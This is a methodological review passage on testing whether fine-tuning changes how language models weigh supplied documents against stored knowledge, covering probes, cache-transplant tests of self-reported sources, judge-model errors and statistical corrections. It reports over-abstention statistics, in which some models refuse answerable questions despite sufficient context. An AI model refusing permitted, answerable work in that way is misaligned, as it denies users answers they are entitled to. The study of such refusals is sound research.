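In an October test closer to source use, Yu and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted their memory and tried to predict which answer the models would choose. The researchers compared the hidden state for each contradicting passage with the state for a passage that agreed with the model's memory. For Llama-3.1-8B, the length of the difference between the two vectors predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.960 on 112 questions. The projection onto v, the method's original score, had an AUC of only 0.593.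 On a second dataset, length again predicted better for Llama, while the two measures were about equally good for Qwen2.5-7B.

The direction v was more useful for changing the answer. Adding a multiple of v to the hidden states switched 24 of 110 Llama answers from memory to context and kept accuracy at 97.8% when the passage agreed with the model's memory. A change of the same size, chosen without regard to v, switched no answers and reduced that accuracy to 70.1%. In longer answers from OLMo-2-7B, steering toward the context raised the average share of claims that came from it from 12.5% to 51.0%, and steering the other way lowered that share to 4.2%.

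The share of Llama questions that moved in the intended direction is 87.5% in every comparison, whether the average effect was large or close to zero, and for Qwen it is always 87.4%. This is hard to explain because one would expect the shares to vary with the size of the effect. The steering results therefore need replication.

To detect a change after fine-tuning, predicting the source of an answer matters more than controlling it. The size of the change in internal state looks like the more promising measure, but it requires a pair of passages, one of which contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Yu and colleagues say that their experiments do not recover the source of an answer when memory and context agree.

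### Activity in the feed-forward layers

Another approach looks for the use of memory in a model's feed-forward networks, which process each token's vector separately in every layer and are thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted the active neurons in these networks in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. In layers 20 to 29, more neurons were active for answers that contradicted the supplied passage than for answers that agreed with it, and suppressing the networks made the contradicting answers less likely. When they combined suppression in eight layers with further training, the model gave its remembered answer in about 6.2% of cases, compared with 7.0% for the same training without suppression. However, according to the paper's description of its dataset, the model had given both the agreeing and the contradicting answers without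 seeing the passage. If so, both groups came from memory, and the extra activity may be a sign of wrong answers. Suppression also raised the model's perplexity on the correct answer from 7.35 to 46.89 when the passage was present, so these networks probably do more than recall facts. A fall in their activity after fine-tuning would therefore not be enough to show that a model had moved toward context.

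### Asking the model where its answer came from

The easiest test is to ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Afendulev and colleagues edited the model's key-value cache to study what determines its reply.

As a model processes a token, each layer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value. For each later token, the model uses the keys to determine how much attention to give each earlier token, and the values supply the information it takes from them. Software keeps these vectors in a cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. A token's cached vectors depend on the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different vectors in the cache after a document about Paris than after one about Ottawa.

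The experimenters could therefore change what the model had stored about an earlier part of the conversation without changing the words. They used facts such as capitals, authors and chemical symbols, and gave all the documents for a fact the same number of tokens so that cache entries from one run would fit into another. After the model had answered, they edited the cache and only then asked about the source. The results were the same for all four models, which had between 7 and 32 billion weights:

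| Edit made after the answer | Reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove a false document | 0% |
| Replace a false document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that supports the answer | 0% |
| Replace the cached question and answer with those from a run that had a different source report | 100% |

In the last row, the two runs had the same question and the same answer, such as "Paris", but only one had a supporting document. After the transplant, the model reported the other run's source, although its own document was still in place.

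The models could quote the replacement documents but evidently did not base their reports on them. They also can't have based the reports only on whether the answer seemed familiar, because the transplant changed the report without changing the answer. The report depends on something the model stored while processing the question and writing the answer. The results were nearly as clear with Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences. Between 97.2% and 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache, and at least 98.4% of "context" reports stayed the same when the document was removed or replaced.

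The stored information also seems related to which source the model uses. Afendulev and colleagues averaged the difference between the values cached with a supporting document and those cached with an irrelevant one. Adding or subtracting this average difference while the two smaller models were answering switched 51–71% of document-based answers to memory-based ones and 73–85% of memory-based answers to document-based ones, even though the instructions favoured the original source.

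None of this shows that the reports are accurate. The experimenters kept only runs in which both the answer and the report matched what they expected, so the 100% in the table describes what happens to expected reports when the cache changes. When a document supported the answer "Paris", they expected the report "context", although the model could have recalled the answer. A model that always reported "context" after a relevant document would pass this test even if it had no information about which source it used.

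A better test is a case where the model sees the false document about Tokyo and still answers "Paris". The instructions in the main experiments made such cases rare, and the filter removed any that occurred. A supplementary experiment included them by warning the models that the document might be wrong. OLMo-3-7B gave the expected answers and reports under both instructions for 48.4% of the facts, and Qwen3-8B did so for 77.9%. The expected report was "knowledge" when the model rejected the false document. This is some evidence that reports can follow the source used and not just the presence of a relevant document, but the reports may have followed the change in instruction. The percentages also don't measure how often the reports were accurate, since a fact could fail because of an unexpected answer.

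### Applying a tool to a model before and after fine-tuning

Source reports are risky for comparing two versions of a model because fine-tuning can change how the model answers the question about its source. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found this kind of change in other judgments by comparing six raw models with their further-trained versions, using both probes and the models' own answers. Probes on the hidden states separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' answers did not. Further training made the answers worse, lowering d′, a measure of how well they distinguish the classes (0 means not at all), by 0.34 on average. Training had the opposite effect on judgments of true and false statements containing negations. Several raw models answered these poorly and improved after training, although probes had perfect or near-perfect scores in every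 model.

A change in source reports after fine-tuning could come from a change in how the model uses information it already had. A probe reads the hidden states instead of the model's reply, but fine-tuning can change those states so that a probe fitted to the starting model no longer works. Fine-tuning can also teach the model new facts, which makes the labels in the probe's training data wrong.

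No published study seems to have applied the same source probe to both a model and its fine-tuned copy. In the closest study, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to the developer's instruct version of each and to a reasoning model built from each. The reasoning models' developers had fine-tuned the base models on about 800,000 examples produced with a stronger model.

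In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the AUC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the dataset used for training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate one. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, an old probe would keep cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 82–86% for the reasoning models. It actually kept 88–98%, partly because the rotation was toward directions in which the prompts hardly vary.

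This is encouraging for source probes, as is the large overlap that Pandere and colleagues found between the important attention heads of raw and instruct models. But harmfulness is a property of the request, which is the same for both versions of the model, while the source of an answer depends on how the model processes the request, which fine-tuning may change. For instance, the models that Lee and colleagues trained with and without documents differed greatly in how much a document altered their internal states.

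The design of the probe may also affect how well it transfers. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) tested transfer between different models and got the best results from mean-shift probes, which have no settings to tune. These probes matched or beat logistic regression tuned on the original model.

A stable AUC is not enough to measure a change of source. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if fine-tuning added a constant to all of them. But to estimate the share of answers that came from the context, researchers have to count the scores on one side of a threshold, and a constant shift can change that count a great deal.

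Ordinary probe errors can also create a false change. Suppose a model takes 90% of its answers from the context both before and after fine-tuning, but the probe's accuracy on answers from each source falls from 92% to 80%. The probe will attribute 83.6% of answers to the context before fine-tuning and 74% afterwards, which looks like a shift of almost ten points toward memory.

The experimenter can correct for this if the error rates are known. Let q be the true share of answers from the context and s the share that the probe attributes to it. Let t be the proportion of read answers that the probe labels "context", and f the proportion of recalled answers that it labels the same way. Then s = tq + f(1 − q), which gives

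q = (s − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this gives (83.6 − 8) / (92 − 8) = 90% before fine-tuning and (74 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 90% afterwards. The experimenter can estimate t and f for each version with AttriWiki's two kinds of prompt, each of which makes only one source available. The correction assumes that the probe makes errors at the same rates when both sources are available, which nobody has shown.

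The estimates also require correct labels for both versions. If fine-tuning teaches a model that Henry III was king during the Battle of Evesham, its answer to a reading prompt with his name in the passage could come from either the passage or stored knowledge. Brink and colleagues say that researchers often need to regenerate the training data and retrain the probe when a model's knowledge changes. Adding a third model to AttriWiki cost them $2.33 in GPT-4o-mini fees and took up to about ten hours on one GPU.

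Datasets built separately for the original and fine-tuned models would contain different facts, so a difference between the probes might come from the facts instead of the models. A fairer comparison would use only names that both models know for the recall prompts and only names that neither knows for the reading prompts. The same probe could then be tested on both models and compared with a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model. This calibration set would have to exclude facts learned during fine-tuning, although the model is most likely to switch from reading to recall on those facts.

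## Separating a change of source from other effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually has several effects at once. A model may learn new facts, write shorter answers, refuse more often or adapt to a prompt format, and each of these can alter the results of claim tracing, removal, conflict tests and probes. Researchers need a control for each of these effects to tell whether the model now relies on a different source.

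### Facts that the model learned or forgot

The simplest control is to ask both versions of the model every test question without a document. This sorts the facts into four groups:

- **Known to both versions.** Memory and context are both available before and after fine-tuning, so a change in the answers to conflict questions can show a change of preference.
- **Learned.** Memory can now compete with the document, so the contextual reliance rate (CRR) will probably fall even if the preference is the same. Removal scores fall for these facts too, as in the regulator example.
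- **Forgotten.** Memory no longer competes, so CRR may rise.
- **Known to neither.** Only the document can supply the answer, so a change here reflects reading ability or willingness to answer.

Asking a question once before fine-tuning and once after is not enough to tell a real change from random variation in the model's answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of sampled responses, both before and after fine-tuning. The probability that one of the two answers is right and the other wrong is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, and in those cases researchers will wrongly class the fact as learned or forgotten.

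Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, developed a finer test that uses 100 answers per question, spread over 20 paraphrases. For a question with three options, it has four steps:

1. If significantly more than half of the answers are refusals or name something other than the options, the model's knowledge is absent.
2. If the remaining answers could plausibly come from random guessing, it is also absent.
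3. Otherwise, a set of likelihood-ratio tests narrows the options to the two leading ones.
4. A binomial test checks whether one of these two is clearly ahead. If so, the knowledge is consistent, and if not, it is conflicting.

Consistent and conflicting knowledge can each be correct or wrong, depending on whether the leading options include the right answer, and absent knowledge is a fifth status. The method distinguishes cases that a single number would merge. For example, if a model's answers split 45%, 45% and 10%, two options are tied for the lead, while a split of 60%, 20% and 20% has one clear leader, yet both distributions have an entropy (a measure of overall uncertainty) of about 1.37 bits.

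Fine-tuning on manuals may turn a model's conflicting knowledge of a fact into consistent knowledge. A test that takes only the most common answer could record the fact as known both before and after training, and miss that the model's stored knowledge had become more likely to override the document.

However, a small change in the answers can change a fact's status if it is near a boundary. When all 100 answers fall on two options, the boundary between conflicting and consistent is a split of about 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues also turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, using GPT-4o to write two wrong options for each. Recognising an answer among three is easier than producing it, so a model may choose correctly and still fail to recall the fact in a free response.

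The method also works with a document in the prompt. Supporting documents raised the share of consistent correct knowledge for all nine models, but they also made some models guess randomly more often, including the Gemma models on Natural Questions. The method could detect whether fine-tuning makes a model guess more when given documents.

### The same questions with different documents

A score obtained with relevant documents combines what the model knows with what it gains from reading. To separate them, researchers can give both versions the same questions with no context, relevant context, irrelevant context and contradicting context. The effect of fine-tuning on the gain from a document is then

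[after, with document − after, without] − [before, with document − before, without]

The electronics study allows this calculation because Oestreich and colleagues used the same requests in each of their four conditions. The PA-RAG variant's F1 was 6.2 points higher than the starting model's, both with relevant context and without context. Adding the relevant document raised F1 by 1.3 points in both models, so by this measure none of the improvement came from better use of the document. The study included no contradicting context, so it cannot show which source a model would follow in a conflict.

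*Don't Pick a Winner* uses a benchmark, GRACE, that keeps each question fixed and varies the context, which may be right, wrong, missing, or a mix of right and wrong information. Any difference in a model's scores across these conditions must therefore come from the context.

Another paired design compares contexts that contain enough information to answer a question with contexts that don't. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) introduced PFaithBench, a set of 3,344 question-and-context pairs, in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*. For questions that require several facts, they replaced one necessary passage with an irrelevant one. For the others, a language model removed or blurred the key information and two students checked the result. For example, one passage dates the start of compulsory education in Massachusetts to 1852, and the altered version omits only the place and the date.

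The prompt tells the model to answer only from the context, or to say "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. There are two ways to fail:

- **Over-answering:** the model answers although the context is insufficient.
- **Over-abstention:** the model refuses although the context is sufficient.

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, counting a model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. By the published averages, 34 of them (35 in the paper's text) over-answered more often than they over-abstained. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, over-answered on 48.7% of the questions and over-abstained on 8.7%. OLMo-3-7B was the clearest exception, over-answering on 12.2% and over-abstaining on 48.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers but treats a justified refusal as an error.

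The paper also defines "leakage" as the share of questions that a model answers correctly without sufficient context, and links over-answering to this use of memory. In the averages for the model families, only 15–41% of over-answers matched the correct answer. Memory probably explains many of these matches, but the other over-answers could be false memories or guesses from what remained of the passage.

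Leakage is also a poor measure of a change in source, because it depends on how often a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on different mixtures of sufficient and insufficient contexts. These are the results on questions that require several facts:

| Training examples with sufficient context | Over-answering | Leakage | Share of over-answers that were correct |
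|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.8% | 10.4% | 58% |
| 75% | 36.1% | 18.5% | 51% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 52.8% | 53% |

Leakage increased fivefold, but when the model did answer, it was right about as often as before. The simplest explanation is that it had the same knowledge each time and only became more likely to answer from it instead of refusing, so the increase in leakage may overstate any move toward memory. Changes in refusal rate also affect conflict tests, where CRR falls when a model refuses more often.

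A further experiment shows why each question should come with both a sufficient and an insufficient context. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on sufficient contexts from one kind of question and insufficient contexts from another, then compared it with a model trained on both contexts for every question. The table lists over-answering first and over-abstention second, in percent.

| Training | Questions that need several facts | Questions that need one fact |
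|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 / 6.5 | 45.4 / 6.0 |
| Sufficient context for several-fact questions, insufficient for one-fact questions | 63.4 / 2.6 | 1.4 / 61.7 |
| The reverse | 3.3 / 95.6 | 83.2 / 1.1 |
| Both contexts for every question | 18.1 / 10.6 | 13.7 / 7.7 |

With mismatched sources, the model mostly learned to answer or refuse based on the kind of question rather than on whether the context was sufficient. A developer who tested refusals only on one-fact questions would see over-answering drop from 45.4% to 1.4% (second row) and might conclude that the model had become very faithful to its documents.

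Pairing is useful mainly because it holds the question constant. The benchmark's combined score, the share of questions a model both answers correctly with sufficient context and correctly refuses without it, seems less informative. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in 65.3% of cases with sufficient context and refused in 51.3% of cases without it. It did both for 33.4% of the questions, almost exactly the product of the two rates.

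### Answer length and style

Shorter answers can raise the share of claims supported by the context without adding any supported claims, as happened in the electronics study. Fine-tuned models can also produce answers that are too long. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B with adapters on questions about a software library. The trained model's answers averaged 86.1 words, while the expected answers averaged 47.6, and 18.4% of the model's answers were longer than any expected answer.

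GPT-4 classed 44% of the answers as correct, 38% as correct with extra details and 18% as wrong. These percentages match 43, 37 and 18 answers out of 98, so the sample is small. Porwal and colleagues compared the length of the answers only with that of the expected answers, not with that of the starting model's answers. Chat models often write long answers, so fine-tuning may have made the answers longer, made them shorter or left their length unchanged.

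Extra details are a problem for any measure based on shares of claims. Suppose a document supports six of the ten claims in an answer. If the fine-tuned model repeats all ten and adds ten more that the document doesn't support, context utilization falls from 60% to 30%, though the model may have used the document just as much. Reporting the number of claims of each type alongside the shares would let readers see that the number of supported claims hadn't changed.

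Another control, which removal scores also need, is to have both models score the same fixed answer. For each model, the experimenter calculates

D = log p(answer | question, document) − log p(answer | question)

and compares D before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the second term removes much of the effect of style, since a model that has learned the phrasing of the expected answers will assign them a higher probability with or without the document.

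An answer written by one of the two models will favour that model's phrasing, so it is better to use one written by neither, or to repeat the test with one answer from each. Summing the log-probabilities over only the tokens that state the fact also helps. In "The maximum output current is 5 A", the document mostly affects the probability of "5". Even then, D will fall if the model has learned the fact during fine-tuning, so researchers should report D separately for facts that both versions knew.

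### Prompt format and decoding

Pandere and colleagues gave both versions of each model the same unformatted prompts. They also chose the remembered answer by a rule that depends only on how the model family splits text into tokens, so both versions had the same target. The difference between the two versions' results therefore can't come from a difference in input. It may still depend on the prompt format, because an instruct model rarely has to complete a bare sentence in normal use.

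The alternative is to give each model its usual format, but then the model and the prompt change together. Testing both versions in both formats takes twice as many runs but separates the two effects. If CRR falls by a similar amount in each format, the cause is probably the model. If it falls in only one, fine-tuning may have changed how the model handles that format.

When Sun and colleagues varied the strength of the instructions, accuracy changed, but the ranking of the context types (agreeing, plausible and implausible) stayed the same. Comparisons between conditions may therefore be more stable than absolute rates.

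Decoding, the rule for choosing each token, can exaggerate a change or add noise. Suppose a model gives the remembered answer a probability of 51% and the context's answer 49%, and fine-tuning reverses these numbers. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the share of context answers rises from 0% to 100%. With sampling, it rises by only two points, and the experimenter needs many responses to detect the change. Either method is legitimate if both models use the same setting. Oestreich and colleagues and Pandere and colleagues used greedy decoding. Xiao and colleagues sampled from the models' unaltered probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues did nearly the same, excluding only the least likely tokens.

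### Errors by the judge

When a language model labels the claims, its mistakes distort the comparison. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity, a, is the share of context-supported claims that the judge labels as supported. Specificity, b, is the share of unsupported claims that it correctly leaves without that label. If the true share of supported claims is q, the measured share is

m = aq + (1 − b)(1 − q)

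With a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each:

- a true share of 30% gives 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38%
- a true share of 40% gives 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44%

So a real increase of 10 points is measured as 6. In general, the measured difference is the real difference multiplied by a + b − 1, here 0.6, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

As with probes, the measured share can change when the true share doesn't if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. For example, 40% of the claims might be context-supported both before and after fine-tuning, but the starting model paraphrases the documents while the fine-tuned one copies their wording. Copied claims are easier to match, so the judge's sensitivity rises from 80% to 95% while its specificity stays at 80%. The measured share then rises from 44% to 0.95 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 50%, the same 6-point increase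 that a real 10-point change produced above.

A judge's accuracy alone isn't enough to correct the share of supported claims it measures. Suppose 30% of claims are actually supported. A judge that accepts all of these and 29% of the unsupported claims is 80% accurate and measures a share of 50%. A judge that accepts only a third of the supported claims and no others is also 80% accurate, but measures a share of 10%. The 80.13% accuracy that Oestreich and colleagues report could therefore come from judges with very different biases.

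The same correction used for probes applies here. People label a random sample of claims from each model, and these labels are used to estimate both error rates for each model and solve the equation for q. The corrected estimate is less precise than m because dividing by a + b − 1, here 0.6, enlarges the random error in m by two thirds, and the estimated error rates are uncertain too. With 100 supported claims in the sample, a sensitivity of 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

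A check that takes less work is to give the judge claims whose correct label is already known. *Beyond Questions* (2026), which uses a language model to compare facts listed by other models with a reference corpus, tried this with triples taken from the corpus. The judge accepted 91.5% of them, and only 2.2% of triples whose object had been swapped for one from a different subject. But artificial examples make a judge look better than it is, because they are easier than real ones. When people checked 200 of the judge's ordinary judgements, they agreed with 84% of the 100 about precision and 75% of the 100 about recall.

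Some errors come from the judge model's own stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether free-text answers matched a gold answer, and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators on 50 examples. Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the annotators and 0.90 between annotators.

One disagreement was over whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The supplied passage said yes and recommended remedies including sandpaper and motor oil. The model repeated this advice, and the gold answer was "Yes", but GPT-4o marked the response incorrect because the methods were dangerous. Sun and colleagues conclude that a judge's own knowledge can bias its verdicts, and they used multiple-choice questions for most of their tasks to avoid this.

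A gap of 0.11 on 50 examples could be due to chance, so the size of this bias is uncertain. Its direction matters more for comparing models. In a conflict test, the context's answer is false, so a model that follows the context more often after fine-tuning will give more answers that the judge is inclined to reject, which would hide part of the change. In claim tracing, a judge that knows a claim is true might instead accept it as supported even if no source states it, so a model that had only become more accurate would appear to use its documents more.

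It may help to instruct the judge, as PFaithBench does, to treat the reference answer as authoritative even if it is counterfactual. However, GPT-4o was also told to compare the response with the gold answer, and it still rejected the toothache response. A direct test would give the judge true and false claims that a document supports equally well and compare how often the judge accepts each.

### Random variation

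Even with perfect labels, two scores may differ by chance, and there are three kinds of variation to consider:

| Variation between | How to estimate it | Published measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model | Generate and score the answers again | Oestreich and colleagues: five runs of the starting model |
| Test questions | Test significance over questions, or resample them | Pandere and colleagues: significance over 764 or 870 prompts |
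| Training runs | Fine-tune again with a different random seed | Neither study |

Greedy decoding should produce nearly the same answers in each of the electronics study's five runs, so much of the variation between runs probably comes from extracting and judging the claims. This variation doesn't include the effect of choosing a different set of 128 requests. For instance, if context utilization had a standard deviation of 20 points across answers, the choice of requests alone would add a standard error of 1.8 points.

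Claims from the same answer tend to resemble one another, so treating thousands of claims as independent would make the results look more precise than they are. Resampling whole answers rather than individual claims is safer.

Because both models answer the same questions, researchers can count the questions on which the answer changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 conflict questions, the answer changes from the context's answer to another one on 60 and the other way on 20. CRR falls by 4 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. If each model had answered a different set of 1,000 questions and both had rates near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the same drop would be much less convincing.

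Testing more questions cannot show how much the result depends on the training run. Pandere and colleagues tested released models and trained none themselves, so their very small p-values show that those particular checkpoints differ, but not that instruction tuning would produce the same difference each time. Retraining with several seeds would measure this variation, and is often affordable for a LoRA adapter. An adapter trained on unrelated text of the same length and format would also be a useful control, since any change it shares with the original adapter is not due to the content of the company's manuals.

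### From results to a conclusion

The table shows the results to expect if fine-tuning had only one of five effects. "Known facts" are those that both versions of the model can state without a document.

| Effect of fine-tuning | Questions without context | Contradicting context | Irrelevant context | Long answers with relevant context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts learned | More correct answers | More memory answers on learned facts, no change on known facts | Little change | Lower removal scores for learned facts |
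| Preference moved to memory | No change | More memory answers and fewer context answers on known facts | Little change, or less copying | Fewer context-supported claims, lower D on known facts |
| Indiscriminate copying of context | No change | More context answers | More claims from the wrong documents, fewer that fit the request | More context-supported claims |
| Shorter answers only | Fewer claims per answer, same knowledge | No change | Fewer claims of every type | Shares may rise, but counts do not, and D stays the same |
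| More refusals | More refusals | Fewer context and memory answers, in about the same ratio | More refusals | Fewer answers, or fewer claims |

Fine-tuning often has several of these effects at once. The following invented example shows how to use the table. A company fine-tunes a model on its manuals and tests it before and after on 400 questions, each with a document that contradicts the manuals. Every response that gives neither the manuals' answer nor the document's is a refusal.

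| Facts (invented data) | Questions | Context / memory / refusal, before | Context / memory / refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to both versions | 200 | 120 / 70 / 10 | 114 / 66 / 20 |
| Learned in fine-tuning | 120 | 108 / 0 / 12 | 70 / 38 / 12 |
| Known to neither | 80 | 72 / 0 / 8 | 68 / 0 / 12 |
| All | 400 | 300 / 70 / 30 | 252 / 104 / 44 |

After fine-tuning, CRR falls from 75% to 63%, which looks like a move toward memory. The company also traces the claims in long answers written with the correct manual page. Before fine-tuning, the average answer makes 20 claims, 8 of them supported by the page. Afterward, it makes 14 claims, 7 of them supported. Context utilization, the share of claims the page supports, therefore rises from 40% to 50%, which looks like a move toward context. When the model is given an irrelevant page, that page supports one claim per answer both before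 and after fine-tuning.

The breakdown resolves the contradiction by showing that 38 of the 48 lost context answers were about learned facts, for which the model previously had no competing memory. On known facts, the context's share of non-refusal answers was 120/190 = 63% before fine-tuning and 114/180 = 63% after, which shows no sign of a changed preference. The share for learned facts is now similar, at 70/108 = 65%. The other ten lost context answers are accounted for by refusals, which rose from 30 to 44.

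The higher context utilization comes from shorter answers, since the number of supported claims fell slightly. The model is unlikely to be copying indiscriminately, because it took no more from the irrelevant page than before. The results therefore fit three rows of the table: new facts learned, shorter answers and more refusals.

Having only 200 known facts limits the evidence against a change of preference. If the two sets of answers were independent, the test could miss a real shift of up to about ten points, though comparing the answers question by question would probably narrow that range. The 38 answers from memory on learned facts matter to the company whatever their cause. If it revises a manual and the new text contradicts what the model learned, some users will get the old answer even though the new manual is in the prompt.
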